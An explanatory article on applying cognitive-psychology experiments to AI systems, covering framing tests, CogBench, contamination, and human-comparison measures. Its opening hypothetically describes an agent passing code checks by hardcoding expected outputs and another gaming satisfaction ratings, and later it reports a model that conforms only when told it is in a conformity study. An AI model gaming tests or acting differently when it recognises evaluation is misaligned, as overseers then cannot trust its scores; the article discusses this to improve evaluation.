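# Using cognitive psychology to evaluate AI systems and select those that reason like people

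## What is being proposed, and why would anyone want it?

Cognitive psychology is the experimental study of how people perceive, learn, reason and decide. Since about 2017, several researchers have proposed running its experiments on AI systems to find out how a system reaches its answers as well as how often they are right. Some of them would also use the results to choose which trained system to keep. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) illustrates the motive with two human negotiators who win the same discount for a client. One listens, works out what the other side cares about, and persuades, while the second makes threats. A client who recorded only the size of the discount would rate them equally and couldn't tell which one to send to a supplier it needs to keep.

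Behavioural scientists use the term equifinality for reaching the same end point by different routes. Cherep and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. A debugging agent can pass every automatic check on a piece of code by repairing the fault, or by writing the expected outputs into the code for the cases that fail. A customer-service agent can earn a "satisfied" rating by resolving the complaint, or by immediately refunding everyone. These two examples are hypothetical, but Cherep and colleagues also collect measured cases from robot control. In one, a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on the standard benchmarks, although such switching can damage a physical robot. In another, a simple oscillator that used no sensor readings competed with learned walking programs,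 and kept working under sensor noise that sharply degraded the learned ones.

Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be two agents' policies (the rules by which they pick actions), $M$ the score, and $\phi$ some property that matters, such as robustness or strategy. If $M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B)$ while $\phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$, the score does not *identify* the property. A good behavioural test adds a measurement $B$, taken from what the agents do, for which $\phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$ implies $B(\pi_A) \neq B(\pi_B)$. Any particular test may not meet this standard, and even with one that does, two agents can differ on $B$ but have the same $\phi$.

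Developers have practical reasons to want such a method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

### How developers train a model, and why copies differ

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large webs of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. The weights start out random, so the network's output is useless at first. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error whenever its output is wrong. Developers choose the examples and the error to reduce, but they don't write the rule the network ends up with. It may learn any regularity in the examples that reduces the error.

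Chance determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. A computer generates both from a single number, the random seed, so changing the seed produces a different network even when the code and data stay the same. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Ten networks that are similar on broad measures could still differ on particular decisions. Developers also save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints.

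Developers train language models in two main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but OpenAI, in an explainer from October 2024, describes such a model as hard to control and liable to produce inappropriate content. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant people can use. Developers have the model imitate good answers, reward it for answers that human judges prefer, and reward it for mathematics or code that a program can check. They also train some models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The distinction matters here because a base model and the assistant made from it may resemble people to different degrees, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) claim in the title of their paper, *Post-training makes large language models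 less human-like*.

A developer may well have dozens of variants of a model, which share a design but differ in seed, checkpoint or post-training, and several may be tied on the usual test score. The proposal is to use a psychological experiment to choose among the tied variants.

### Three standards for judging a decision

Both negotiators in the opening example are people, so a test of whether a system behaves like a person would not separate them. The persuader is preferable because the client wants a negotiator who persuades. It therefore helps to distinguish three standards.

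Human-likeness is how closely a system's pattern of decisions, including errors, matches people's on the same tasks. The normative answer is what logic, probability theory or a stated theory of rational choice requires. Intended reasoning is how the designers want the system to make decisions, whether or not people reason that way. Designers sometimes put parts of this in writing. For example, OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave.

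A classic puzzle about taxis shows all three in conflict. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and in the usual version of the puzzle such a witness is right 80% of the time. Asked which colour the cab was, most people trust the witness, neglect the proportions and say blue. Probability theory gives green as the more likely answer. Out of 100 such accidents, 15 involve a blue cab, and the witness calls 12 of those blue. The other 85 involve a green cab, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of those blue. Only 12 of the 29 reports of "blue", or about 41%, are therefore correct.

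Suppose an insurer builds a system to handle such claims. Its designers do not want the system to blame a company for having a large fleet or on the word of a single witness. They want it to hold the claim open and ask for repair records, whereas people answer blue and the normative answer is green. A developer who asks for a model that "reasons well" about this case has not specified which of these three responses the model should give.

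Published work does not always distinguish between possible and typical human answers. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave a language model twelve well-known puzzles and counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. One puzzle shows four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. The accepted answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose A and 4. The model chose A and 7, which counted as human-like because it was correct. This scoring is a reasonable check that a person might give the same answer, but it is far too lenient as a measure of whether the model decides the way people typically do.

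### From artificial cognitive psychology to behavioural tests

Psychologists had used neural networks as models of the human mind for decades before anyone seriously proposed using psychology to study neural networks. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, proposed this under the name "artificial cognitive psychology". It starts from a puzzle posed by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, animal, white thing or even undetached rabbit parts, and one example cannot settle which. Children nevertheless learn words from single examples, and developmental psychologists explain this by built-in or acquired preferences that rule out most of the possible meanings. One such preference is shape bias, the tendency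 to extend a new name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. A network that learns a category from one picture faces the same problem, so it must also have preferences of some kind.

To find out what a network relies on, researchers first propose a property that a person can judge by eye. They work out how the network should respond to various inputs if it does rely on that property, then build and run examples that could prove the prediction wrong. A probe task is a test whose items get different answers depending on how the test-taker decides, and psychologists have long been collecting such tests. When Ritter and colleagues ran one, networks with the same design and almost the same accuracy differed markedly in how strongly they favoured shape, depending on the random seed. Barrett and Ritter (2017) concluded in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive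 Psychology* that a single trained network is as poor a basis for generalising as a single human subject.

The idea of *selecting* a network on these grounds comes from the same work. A developer who finds an unwanted bias can change the network's design or its training data. If neither is practical, Ritter and colleagues suggest, the developer could stop training at a suitable moment or pick a suitable random seed. They did not test this. They also gave a case in which the human preference for shape would be undesirable. Colour often defines a fruit better than shape does, so anyone building a fruit classifier should be wary of networks that favour shape. Still, they thought a shape bias was desirable more often than not.

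*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) widened the programme from psychology to the behavioural sciences in general, with the study of animals as the main model. A researcher can observe one machine under many conditions or compare several machines under the same condition. Computer scientists ordinarily do neither when they try to raise a benchmark score, and Rahwan and colleagues argued that methods designed to maximise performance are poorly suited to observation. They also warned against excessive anthropomorphism. Machines may have forms of intelligence unlike anything in biology, so a method borrowed from psychology can be useful even where the explanation that accompanies it in people is false of machines.

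Language models made it much easier to borrow experiments from psychology, because an experimenter can give the model roughly the same text that human participants read. Binz and Schulz treated GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, as a participant in a psychological experiment. They did this partly because the newest models already beat people on most standard benchmarks, so researchers learned less from another high score. They also noted that psychologists design their experiments to separate different ways of solving a task, which benchmarks mostly do not. In the preprint, Binz and Schulz (2022) asked whether such models learn and think like people, while in the published version they asked whether the models do something intelligent. The same experiments can address either question, but a result that favors a model on one may count against it on the other.

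*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gave the field its current name and explained its logic. The experimenter looks for a behaviour that should differ depending on whether a model has some capacity, and uses controls to exclude other explanations. The experimenter should be slow to infer from a failure that the capacity is missing, since people who can do arithmetic also make mistakes. Asking the model about itself is a weak substitute for experiments, because its answers to questionnaires about personality or morality change with the wording of the prompt. Hagendorff and colleagues contrast this approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model by examining its weights and internal activity. Behavioural experiments work on very large models and on commercial ones whose internals are secret, but they often leave the mechanism unexplained,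 as Ritter and colleagues had already conceded.

By 2026 attention had moved to agents. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) is one of several proposals to adapt psychological measurement to them, and *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) lists both benchmark scores and human-likeness ratings as insufficient on their own. Cherep and colleagues make the fullest case. They would keep benchmarks, which work well when the score identifies the property of interest. But they argue that a missing property can't be added to the list of scores until someone has discovered it and found a way to measure it, which is what behavioural tests are for. To the stronger objection that only results matter, they answer that how an agent acts is often the best available evidence of what results it will produce when conditions change. This is an empirical claim, and the robot controllers support it,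 but a few cases from robotics are not enough to establish it for language models.

Cherep and colleagues also suggest that developers can use the findings of a behavioural test to train an agent, constrain it or choose between models, and then test the result again. But their standard is mostly intended reasoning. They want agents that are robust and act as users would wish, and they are open to studying agents without using humans as the standard. Support for running the experiments is therefore much broader in this literature than support for preferring the model that looks most human.

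### A different use of cognitive science

Within AI safety, cognitive science is better known for its use in studying the human judgements that models are trained on. Post-training depends on people judging a model's outputs, and their limited attention, biases and moral blind spots can distort the training signal. The *Cognitive Science* agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covers ways to limit this distortion, including whether to give more weight to judgements that raters are confident about and whether raters should discuss a case before scoring it. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a workshop at the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 conference, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures, given that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two things a person prefers.

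That research studies human raters and treats their errors as contamination, whereas the proposal described here studies the model. The two lines of work are connected, since Binz was listed to speak at the workshop about post-training and human-likeness. They can also conflict. If raters' biases enter a model through their feedback, the Institute's researchers would consider that a fault to repair, but the model's human-likeness score might well rise.

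### Two claims

The proposal claims that psychological experiments reveal differences between models that ordinary benchmarks miss, and that it is worth the effort to select the model that reasons as people do, or as its designers intended. The first claim could be true without the second. Model variants might differ clearly on an experimental task but serve their users equally well, or the difference might vanish when the tasks change. To justify selection, a developer would have to show that the chosen variant does better on tests that played no part in training or choosing it. The variant that reasons most like people may also not be the one that reasons most as intended, so evidence for selecting on one criterion does not by itself support selecting on the other.

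## How do you run a psychology experiment on an AI model?

To build a probe task, an experimenter needs a guess about what the model relies on and some rival guesses to test it against, and much of the skill is in coming up with the rivals.

Suppose a developer suspects that a medical advice model's recommendations depend on how a treatment is worded as well as how effective it is. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and people are prone to it. To test for it, the developer could describe the treatment as having a 90% survival rate in one prompt and a 10% mortality rate in another. The two rates are equivalent, so a model that uses only that information should recommend the treatment equally often in both cases, while a model that reacts to the pleasant or unpleasant word should recommend it more often when the prompt uses "survival".

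A model could also favour the survival version by following a much cruder rule, that a bigger percentage means a better treatment. To tell the rules apart, the developer needs a second pair of prompts about a weaker treatment.

| What the model relies on | 90% survival or 10% mortality | 40% survival or 60% mortality |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | No difference | No difference |
| The tone of the word | More recommendations under "survival" | More recommendations under "survival" |
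| The size of the number | More recommendations under "survival" | More recommendations under "mortality" |

A treatment with 10% survival would be a poor choice for the second pair because the model might reject it under either wording, leaving no difference to find.

Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, use the word "diagnostic" for tasks that test theories of the mind in this way. They also point out that a simple task has more possible solutions than a complex one, so a network trained on a simplified version of a task may learn a solution that people don't use.

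### Rivals and controls

People who study animals and infants have long had to work this way, because their subjects can't explain themselves. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws on their experience in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 conference talk. Her first case is Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading faces for a sign to stop tapping.

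Her other case is a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful characters. A second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, infants preferred the hinderer. The original team disputed this with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks this kind of exchange is common in psychology and far too rare in AI evaluation. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, likewise recommends using the methods of developmental psychology to find out what underlies a model's behaviour.

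The bounce was a confound in the 2007 study because the two scenes differed in more than the helping. For a language model, it is safest to write each item twice and change only the feature being tested. *CogBias* (2026), a set of bias tests for language models, pairs every item that contains a trigger, such as an irrelevant number, with a control version without it. In the medical example, the patient, the disease, the cost, the order of the options and any instructions before the question should all stay the same.

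Those prior instructions can easily hide the effect an experiment is meant to measure. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether a language model is more willing to grant a costly request from someone who has just done it a favour. When one sentence in the prompt described the model as warm and cooperative, it agreed every time, whether or not it had received a favour. When the sentence described it as sceptical and independent-minded, it almost never agreed, so the experiment measured the effect of the description instead of the favour.

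### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and normally draws one at random, so its answer can change from run to run. The experimenter therefore asks the same question many times, starting a new conversation each time so that no answer influences the next. For example, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models 157 questionnaire items in two languages, repeating each item five times under each of two prompts, for a total of 14,130 queries per prompt.

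Suppose the medical model recommends the treatment in 80 of 100 runs under the survival wording and in 55 of 100 under the mortality wording. The framing effect is 25 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{100}+\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{100}}\approx 0.125$$

or 12.5 points, so the data fit a true effect of anything from about 12.5 to 37.5 points. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

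But this margin covers only random variation in one model's answers to two prompts. It also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its answers. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. Since 80% and 55% are both more than half, the medical model would then recommend the treatment every time under both wordings, and the framing effect would disappear without any change to the model's weights.

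Running one model a hundred times is more like asking one person the same question a hundred times, with each answer forgotten, than like testing a hundred people. People differ in age, training and temperament, so a researcher who samples them well can generalise to others. Bose met this problem when testing for the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. The model stated a preference and guessed how many others would agree, and Bose compared the guess with other runs of the same model. Because those runs agreed with one another far more than people do, the model seemed to underestimate agreement by between 3.8 and 18.5 points, the opposite of the human error. Bose treats this as an artefact and recommends comparing the guesses with an outside population.

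The developer could make better use of the same 200 runs by spreading them over ten treatments, with ten runs per wording for each. If the ten resulting framing effects average 25 points with a standard deviation of 30, the margin of error is $2.26\times 30/\sqrt{10}$, or about 21 points. The estimate is less precise, but it is now evidence about treatments in general. A claim about every model trained with the same recipe would also require testing several such models.

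Finally, the developer gives the same items to people. Each person should usually see only one wording of a treatment, since people remember the first wording when they read the second. Even if the effect were 25 points in both people and the model, the wording might sway them on different treatments, so a measure of human-likeness has to compare them item by item.

### CogBench, and what a fitted parameter adds

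In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) assembled seven experiments from the psychology of learning and decision-making and ran them on 35 language models. Besides scoring performance, they took ten measures of how each model approached the tasks.

| Experiment | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and urns | Estimates which urn a ball came from | Weight on prior odds; weight on new evidence |
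| Horizon task | Picks between two slot machines, once or six times | Directed exploration; random exploration |
| Restless bandit | Picks between machines that swap payouts, and rates its confidence | Metacognition (whether confidence tracks accuracy) |
| Instrumental learning | Learns which machines pay in four casinos | Learning rate; optimism bias |
| Two-step task | Travels between planets for treasure | Model-basedness (planning from a picture of the task) |
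| Temporal discounting | Chooses between money now and more money later | Preference for immediate gains |
| Balloon task | Inflates a balloon for reward until it cashes out or the balloon pops | Risk-taking |

The urn task is a simpler version of the taxi puzzle. A wheel has ten sections, six marked F and four marked J. Someone spins it to choose urn F or urn J and then draws a ball from that urn. Urn F holds eight red balls and two blue ones, and urn J holds two red and eight blue. If the ball is red, how likely is it that it came from urn F? Before the draw, the odds in favor of urn F are 6 to 4, or 1.5. Drawing a red ball is four times as likely from urn F as from urn J. Multiplying 1.5 by 4 gives odds of 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86.

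After many such items with different numbers, Coda-Forno and colleagues fit an equation to the model's answers:

$$\log(\text{stated odds})=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{odds from the wheel})+\beta_2\log(\text{odds from the ball})$$

Probability theory requires $\beta_0=0$ and $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$. A weight of zero means the model's answers don't depend on that source. People give the wheel and the ball roughly similar weights, both below one.

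The fitted weights can distinguish between models that have the same average error. Suppose one model ignores the wheel and another ignores the ball. On the item above, they answer 0.80 and 0.60. On a second item, the wheel favours F by 8 to 2, while urn F holds six red and four blue balls and urn J the reverse. The correct answer is again 0.86, but now the two models answer 0.60 and 0.80. Both have an average error of about 0.16 over the two items, but the first has $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=1$, while the second has $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0$. The difference would matter to an insurer settling taxi claims, because the first model would rely on the witness alone, however rare blue cabs were.

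In the two-step task, the model spends 20 days looking for treasure. Each day it boards a spaceship for planet X or planet Y, and the ship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time. On arrival, the model picks one of two aliens to trade with, and the alien hands over treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of handing over treasure drifts over time. The prompt lists everything that has happened so far.

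Trips on which the ship lands in the wrong place help distinguish planning from simple learning. Suppose the model boards for Y, lands on X by accident, and finds treasure there. A simple learner repeats whatever came before a reward, so it boards for Y again. A planner switches to X because boarding for X is the more reliable way to get back to the treasure. If the model finds junk on X instead, a simple learner switches, while a planner boards for Y again. The researchers calculate how strongly the effect of a reward on repeating a choice depends on whether the ship reached its intended destination. A large value indicates planning, and people show a mixture of planning and simple learning. By design, both approaches earn the same amount of treasure on average, so the task is a good laboratory example of two agents that can't be distinguished by their scores.

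In the balloon task, LLaMA-2-70, a base model from Meta, got the same performance score as the chat version made from it, even though the two were at opposite extremes of risk-taking.

Fitted weights may mean very little if the equation fits the answers badly. A weight of zero on the wheel means that the model's answers don't vary with the wheel, but it doesn't show that the model calculates anything resembling odds. People who take more risks with the balloon also report taking more risks in life, but Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown such a link for language models.

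### When the agent's choices change what comes next

In the framing experiment, the model answers only once. In the two-step task, its earlier choices affect what it reads next, which matters a great deal for agents. Many studies avoid this complication by replaying a human participant's history. The model reads what the person has seen and done so far, and the researchers check how well it predicts the person's next choice. This makes the comparison well controlled, but the model returns to the human's path after every prediction, so its own unusual decisions never affect what it sees later.

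In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) turned 25 psychological tasks into environments in which an agent's own choices determine what happens. An agent can then reach situations that no participant faced, which makes its choices difficult to score. To address this, they trained a small neural network for each task on the choices of more than 500 people. The network estimates how likely a person would be to make each of the agent's choices, given what had happened to the agent so far.

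Cao and colleagues also compared replay with free play on four tasks. In replay, the agent proposed an action at each step but had to follow a preset path generated by the network trained on people. Its proposals differed from the path about half the time. In two-thirds of rounds of one planning task, agents playing freely faced different second-stage options from those in the matching replay. The researchers also gave the agents several kinds of memory, from the full history to the last six events. In four of eight comparisons, the memory that made the agent look most human in replay was not the one that did so in free play.

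In interactive tests, an agent can score as humanlike without behaving like a person. In the N-back task, the participant says whether the current item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Most items don't match. An agent that always answered "non-match" would do no better than chance if matches and non-matches counted equally, but the human-trained network would assign its choices a higher probability than those of real people. In the planning task, one agent scored above the human reference while choosing the same first door almost 96% of the time, against about 50% for the simulated people. The researchers therefore looked at whole sequences of behaviour as well as the step-by-step score. They also warn that the network's predictions are guesses when an agent strays far from anything people did. The best remedy would be to put people in the situations the agents created and record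 what they choose.

### When the model already knows the test

Models are trained on textbooks that describe classic experiments, so they may answer from memory. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four popular psychological questionnaires. The models could recall items, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. One way to detect memorization is to reword known test items. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points in law and ethics but only by about 2 in history.

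A bolder change to a test also changes the correct answer. A well-known puzzle tests whether a model can track a false belief. A bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character reads the label without looking inside. Several language models correctly inferred that the character expects chocolate. *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a variation by the psychologist Tomer Ullman in which the bag is transparent. The character can now see the popcorn, but the models Ullman tested in 2023 still answered that the character expects chocolate.

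A model may also recognise the experiment and behave as its subjects are supposed to. To separate this from memory of the items, Bose ran each experiment in four versions. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook's or newly invented. In one of the experiments, Solomon Asch's study of conformity, people judge the length of a line after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer, and about a third go along with the group. The open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model conformed in 83% of trials with the textbook content and 39% with invented content. In some answers it gave the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

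The same model's framing results should worry the developer in the medical example. The model chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Without a label, the framing effect was about 2 points. With the label, it was 62 points on the textbook problem and 79 on an invented one, against roughly 50 for people. Depending on one line of the prompt, a researcher could report this model as immune to framing or as more susceptible to it than people. The 2-point figure also needs careful interpretation, because without the label the model chose the certain outcome nearly every time, which left little room for the wording to change its choices.

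Researchers can easily leave psychological terms out of the prompt, but a model might still recognise the experiment from its scenario. It is also unclear whether the label affects a model's answers by helping it recognise the experiment, since the model may simply treat "a study of conformity" as an instruction to conform. As a next step, Bose proposes giving an experiment the wrong label, which would help to separate these explanations.

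Inventing new test items can also remove relevant knowledge along with the memorised answers. This happened in a test of anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it. On an index where 0 means no pull and 1 means adopting the number outright, people score about 0.49. The model scored 0 on real quantities, which it had learned, and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented ones, for which the anchor was its only information and using it may have been sensible. Items about which the model has some information would be a fairer test. CogBench offers a partial solution by using a program to generate fresh numbers for six of its seven tasks, so the exact answers can't be in the training data even if the stories are.

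### Wording, option order and refusals

People also respond to wording, but small language models can respond to details that most people would barely notice. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion weights, asking each model to answer as one of five described people. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the description, the instruction, the question and the answer symbols (1 to 5, for instance, or A to E), and tried all 625 combinations. Switching between equivalent prompts typically moved the answers by half a step to a full step on a five-step scale. Changing the instruction or the symbols usually mattered more than paraphrasing the question. For many items, these changes together explained more of the variation in answers than which person the model was meant to be.

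The result comes from small models answering questionnaires with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it may overstate the problem for larger models making decisions. The remedy takes little extra work either way. The experimenter writes several equivalent prompts, runs each one in every condition of the experiment, and reports both the average effect and how much it varies between prompts. The experimenter should also run all the prompts in the same period. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* ran one prompt in April and the other in June, so it could not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of any change to the deployed models in between.

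To control for option order, researchers usually present each question with the options in both orders. A model that always picks option 1 then scores exactly 50%.

Experimenters need to record refusals separately. When Bose asked a model to divide points between members of two groups, it refused in up to 24% of trials, but far less often when the prompt gave it a personality. The remaining answers therefore came from a different selection of trials in each condition. The analysis program at first classified these refusals as formatting errors because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model used curly ones.

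### Fair comparison with people

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a creature knows (competence) from what it shows in a particular test (performance). For example, an infant stares, apparently surprised, at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, which suggests the infant knows that things fall. The same infant may still drop a toy because poor motor control limits its performance. People and machines have different limits of this sort, and Firestone suggests three ways to allow for them.

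One approach is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a vision network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, fooling them took changes large enough that the cat looked doglike to people too.

Another method is to give people the machine's limitation. One network labelled a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", which seems less bizarre given that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they chose the machine's label more often than they would have by chance.

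Sometimes it is fairer to test people and models with different materials. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Neural networks seemed to decline gradually, but they had been tested on patches taken from experiments on people. With patches chosen for the network, its accuracy dropped as sharply as people's did.

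Allowances like these can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught one sign language, and he still didn't learn its grammar.

A fair comparison also requires testing people on the same items instead of assuming that they would get them right. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". Mitchell and a colleague tested both people and GPT models on letter puzzles, such as working out what "pqrs" becomes if "abc" becomes "abd". When they changed the order of the alphabet, people did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Mitchell also asked people and three reasoning models to state the rule behind their answers to some grid puzzles. When the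 answer was correct, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the models received the coloured grids as rows of digits. The stated rule also may not be the one that produced the answer.

The way a model has to respond also affects how well it does, especially for weaker models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 open models on the same problems in more and less demanding ways. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the easier version, the researchers checked whether it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3. For grammar, they similarly compared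 asking a model which of two sentences is correct with checking which one it gave a higher probability.

Models did better with the less demanding methods, and the gap was widest for smaller models and those with less training. This complicates comparisons between checkpoints, because a later checkpoint may seem to reason differently from an earlier one when it has only become better at following the question. Reading probabilities directly reduces that risk, but they aren't available for many commercial models, so an experimenter may have to ask the model to choose between two answers and present them in both orders.

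## How do you measure whether a model decides as people do?

The simplest way to compare a model with people is to give them the same items and count how many each gets right. But a person and a model that both score 80 out of 100 may have missed entirely different items. Researchers have several ways to check for such differences, and a model can seem human-like on one measure but not on another.

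### Shared mistakes

Error consistency is a measure of how far two decision-makers go wrong on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two people rate things alike:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate decision-makers will agree on many items by chance, because both are usually right. If a person and a model are each 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance. If they agree on 68 of 100 items, kappa is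 0. If they agree on 84, it is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Each makes 20 mistakes, and in the second case 12 of these are on the same items, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on altered pictures, some of which showed one object with the surface texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. On the texture pictures, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066. It made nearly the same mistakes as ResNet-50 (the kappa between them was 0.711), even though it led a benchmark for resemblance to the primate brain.

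Kappa treats all wrong answers alike. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a lorry, they count as agreeing. Kappa also requires a correct answer, so it can't be used for choices between gambles that depend on taste. And it needs many mistakes to be reliable. With 100 items and 80% accuracy, two decision-makers whose errors are unrelated can easily get a kappa anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.2 by chance.

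Kappa can also be low because the model is more accurate than people. Suppose that, on 100 items, a person is 80% accurate and a model 95%, and the person makes all five of the model's mistakes too. They agree on 85 items, compared with 77 expected by chance, so kappa is only about 0.35. A developer who ranked variants by kappa might therefore favour a less accurate one because it makes mistakes as often as people do.

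### Predicting what people will choose

Negative log-likelihood scores a model by the probability it gives to the choice a person actually made. If that probability is $p$, the score is $-\ln p$. A probability of 0.7 gives a score of 0.36, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. The researcher averages the scores over all the choices, and a lower average is better. The measure works for gambles and other matters of taste because it doesn't require a correct answer.

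Suppose a person is offered the same gamble 100 times and accepts it 70 times, in no particular pattern. A model that always gives acceptance a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or about 0.61. A second model always gives acceptance a probability of 0.99. Its best guess is right just as often, but its average log loss is 1.39, twice that of a model that gives each option a probability of 0.5. So a model can have a high log loss because its probabilities are too extreme, even when it correctly predicts what people usually do.

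No model could do better than 0.61 here, because the person's own choices vary. Psychologists call this limit the noise ceiling, although it is a floor when lower scores are better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) point out in *Centaur* that this limit is usually unknown, and that perfect prediction is possible only if behaviour is completely regular. The number of options also matters, since guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.39 with four. An average score of 0.61 could therefore be excellent in one experiment and very poor in another.

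The most direct way to estimate the ceiling is to give the same people the same items twice and measure how often they give the same answer. For error consistency, a model can be compared with the agreement between people, which makes 0.331 a more sensible target than 1 on the texture pictures. A third method is to train a flexible network on a very large number of human choices and use its score as an estimate of the limit. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, recommend this for experiments like those in the network's training data. They cite a network trained on 82.8 million moves in a board game, which revealed failures in a psychological model of how people play it. However, such a network's score is only a lower bound on how predictable people are, because a better network might predict them more accurately.

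A model can also predict people very well without behaving like them. Imagine a participant who plays one slot machine for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays another for the remaining 45. A model that gives a probability of 0.98 to repeating the last choice, whatever the machines pay, has an average log loss of about 0.06. Playing by itself, it would switch machines about twice, at random moments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a similar repetition rule to argue that researchers should test a model's own behaviour as well as its predictions. Cao and colleagues let their agents play freely for the same reason.

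### Comparing methods and concepts

Researchers can also compare people and a model on fitted weights like those in CogBench. Unlike a single agreement score, these weights show *how* the model differs from people, but they cover only what the equation includes. For example, two gamblers with the same fitted appetite for risk may still take risks on different bets.

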